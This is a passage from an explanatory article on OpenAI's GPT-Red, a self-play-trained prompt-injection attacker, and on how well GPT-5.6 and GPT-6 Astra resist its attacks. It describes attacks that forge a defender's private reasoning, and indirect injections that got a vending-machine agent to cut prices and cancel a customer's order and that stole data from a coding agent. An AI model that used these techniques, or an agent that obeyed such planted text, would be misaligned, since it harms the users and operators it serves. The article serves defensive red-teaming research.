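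The tests may also favour self-play. Five of the paper's six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks from OpenAI's own attackers, and four of those five come entirely from trained attackers. A defender trained against a trained attacker would have seen more attacks like these than one trained against a prompted attacker. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people attack and defend passwords, so separate results for it would be a better test.

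The researchers also tried the reverse, training only the attacker. Those attackers did well against the defender they trained against but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat a few strategies. The paper mentions this result without showing the data. The result is consistent with the complaint about frozen opponents that motivated Self-RedTeam, and it comes from much larger models.

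Wallace and colleagues also saved attackers and defenders at several points in a self-play run and matched them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, including the early defenders. An attacker that kept forgetting its old skills would not show this pattern. The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training, as the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker moved on to another, but the attacker seems to have accumulated strategies rather than cycled through them.

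### GPT-5.6 trained against a finished attacker

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in some of its ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would still follow instructions and behave honestly. Self-RedTeam similarly uses supervised examples to preserve conversational ability.

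OpenAI trained the commercial model GPT-5.6 separately from these defenders. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company used the attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished its own training. OpenAI plans to use the stronger model to train the next attacker, so training would proceed in rounds, each lasting one generation of models.

The production results therefore support using self-play to build a strong attacker, but they don't show that the released model needs to learn alongside it. The controlled experiment doesn't settle this either, because its frozen attackers had no attack training. Adding a fourth attacker, trained first and then frozen, would show how much the defender gains from an opponent that keeps adapting.

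OpenAI has also not published a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. It compares GPT-5.6 with older models that differ in many other ways, and some of those had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. That training began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested GPT-Red as an attacker by repeating a 2025 competition in which people had tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

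Training does not explain the whole gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the human testers on average when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the defender. It did much better once it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red, which could also do so, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red also did well outside the competition. After practising on a simulation, it got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

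OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model of four months earlier. An August update to the model's safety documentation added results for indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, and notes that OpenAI ran the tests itself.

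How safe GPT-5.6 looks depends heavily on the choice of attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports a much higher figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% of which had worked on GPT-5. All of the following results are OpenAI's own:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |
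| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, against Sol | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Text imitating the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Strong attacks and types of task held out of training | 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

The last row shows the most demanding test. The researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area, and the whole area of coding agents, out of training. Some failures came from ambiguous tasks or grading mistakes, but GPT-5.6 was still far from fully robust to unfamiliar attacks.

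Even a rate of 3.8% matters to a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes this point about hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, 20 attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{20} \approx 54\%$$

The true figure would probably be lower, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others and repeated attempts on a resistant one may all fail. OpenAI also ran the test without the other safeguards it applies to its models in public use.

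The company says that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no scores for either claim.

### Later results on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on tests with GPT-Red. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

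Gray Swan, an outside company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, an improvement of roughly 3.5 times. The models may be learning to resist GPT-Red's attacks faster than they learn to resist attacks in general. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the difference.

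GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, so its 27.0% on the newer collection shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks goes out of date.

The system card also has the closest thing to a production result on jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts from GPT-Red and other attackers and reports high refusal rates. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. Older models did worse, but the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so that comparison was bound to favour Astra. Astra also improved against attackers that adapted over several messages, which is more convincing because OpenAI had kept those attackers out of Astra's training.

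### A disputed discovery

OpenAI presented one of GPT-Red's attacks as new. The attacker inserts text that resembles the defender's private reasoning, and the defender treats that text as its own earlier conclusion. The attack worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

After MIT Technology Review published its article, a second research team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack at around the same time. The work was part of a winning entry in a competition OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner names Charles Ye and Jasmine C. as the people behind the entry, which they called chain-of-thought forgery. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described theirs in a blog post, and updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work.

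Regardless of who found this attack first, people found it without a large training run. That weakens the case that self-play discovers attacks human testers would miss, but GPT-Red can still produce many variations quickly. OpenAI uses it partly for this, giving it attacks that people have found and asking for variants. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising but that human expertise would remain important.

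### What this means for sharing weights

None of the GPT-Red experiments trains one model as both attacker and defender. Training separate attackers and defenders together works with large models and realistic tasks, but a shared model might have done better or worse with the same computing power.

GPT-Red's closest connection to single-model self-play is that it began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and then attacked GPT-5.5, among other models. Wang and colleagues argue that a model is well placed to find its own weaknesses, and a separate copy could have much of that advantage even without sharing the original's updates. This could be tested by comparing GPT-Red's success against GPT-5.5 with that of an equally capable attacker from a different model family.

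OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for security reasons, which it could not do if the same model were both attacker and defender. A company with this concern would keep the attacker separate even if sharing weights produced a somewhat better defender.
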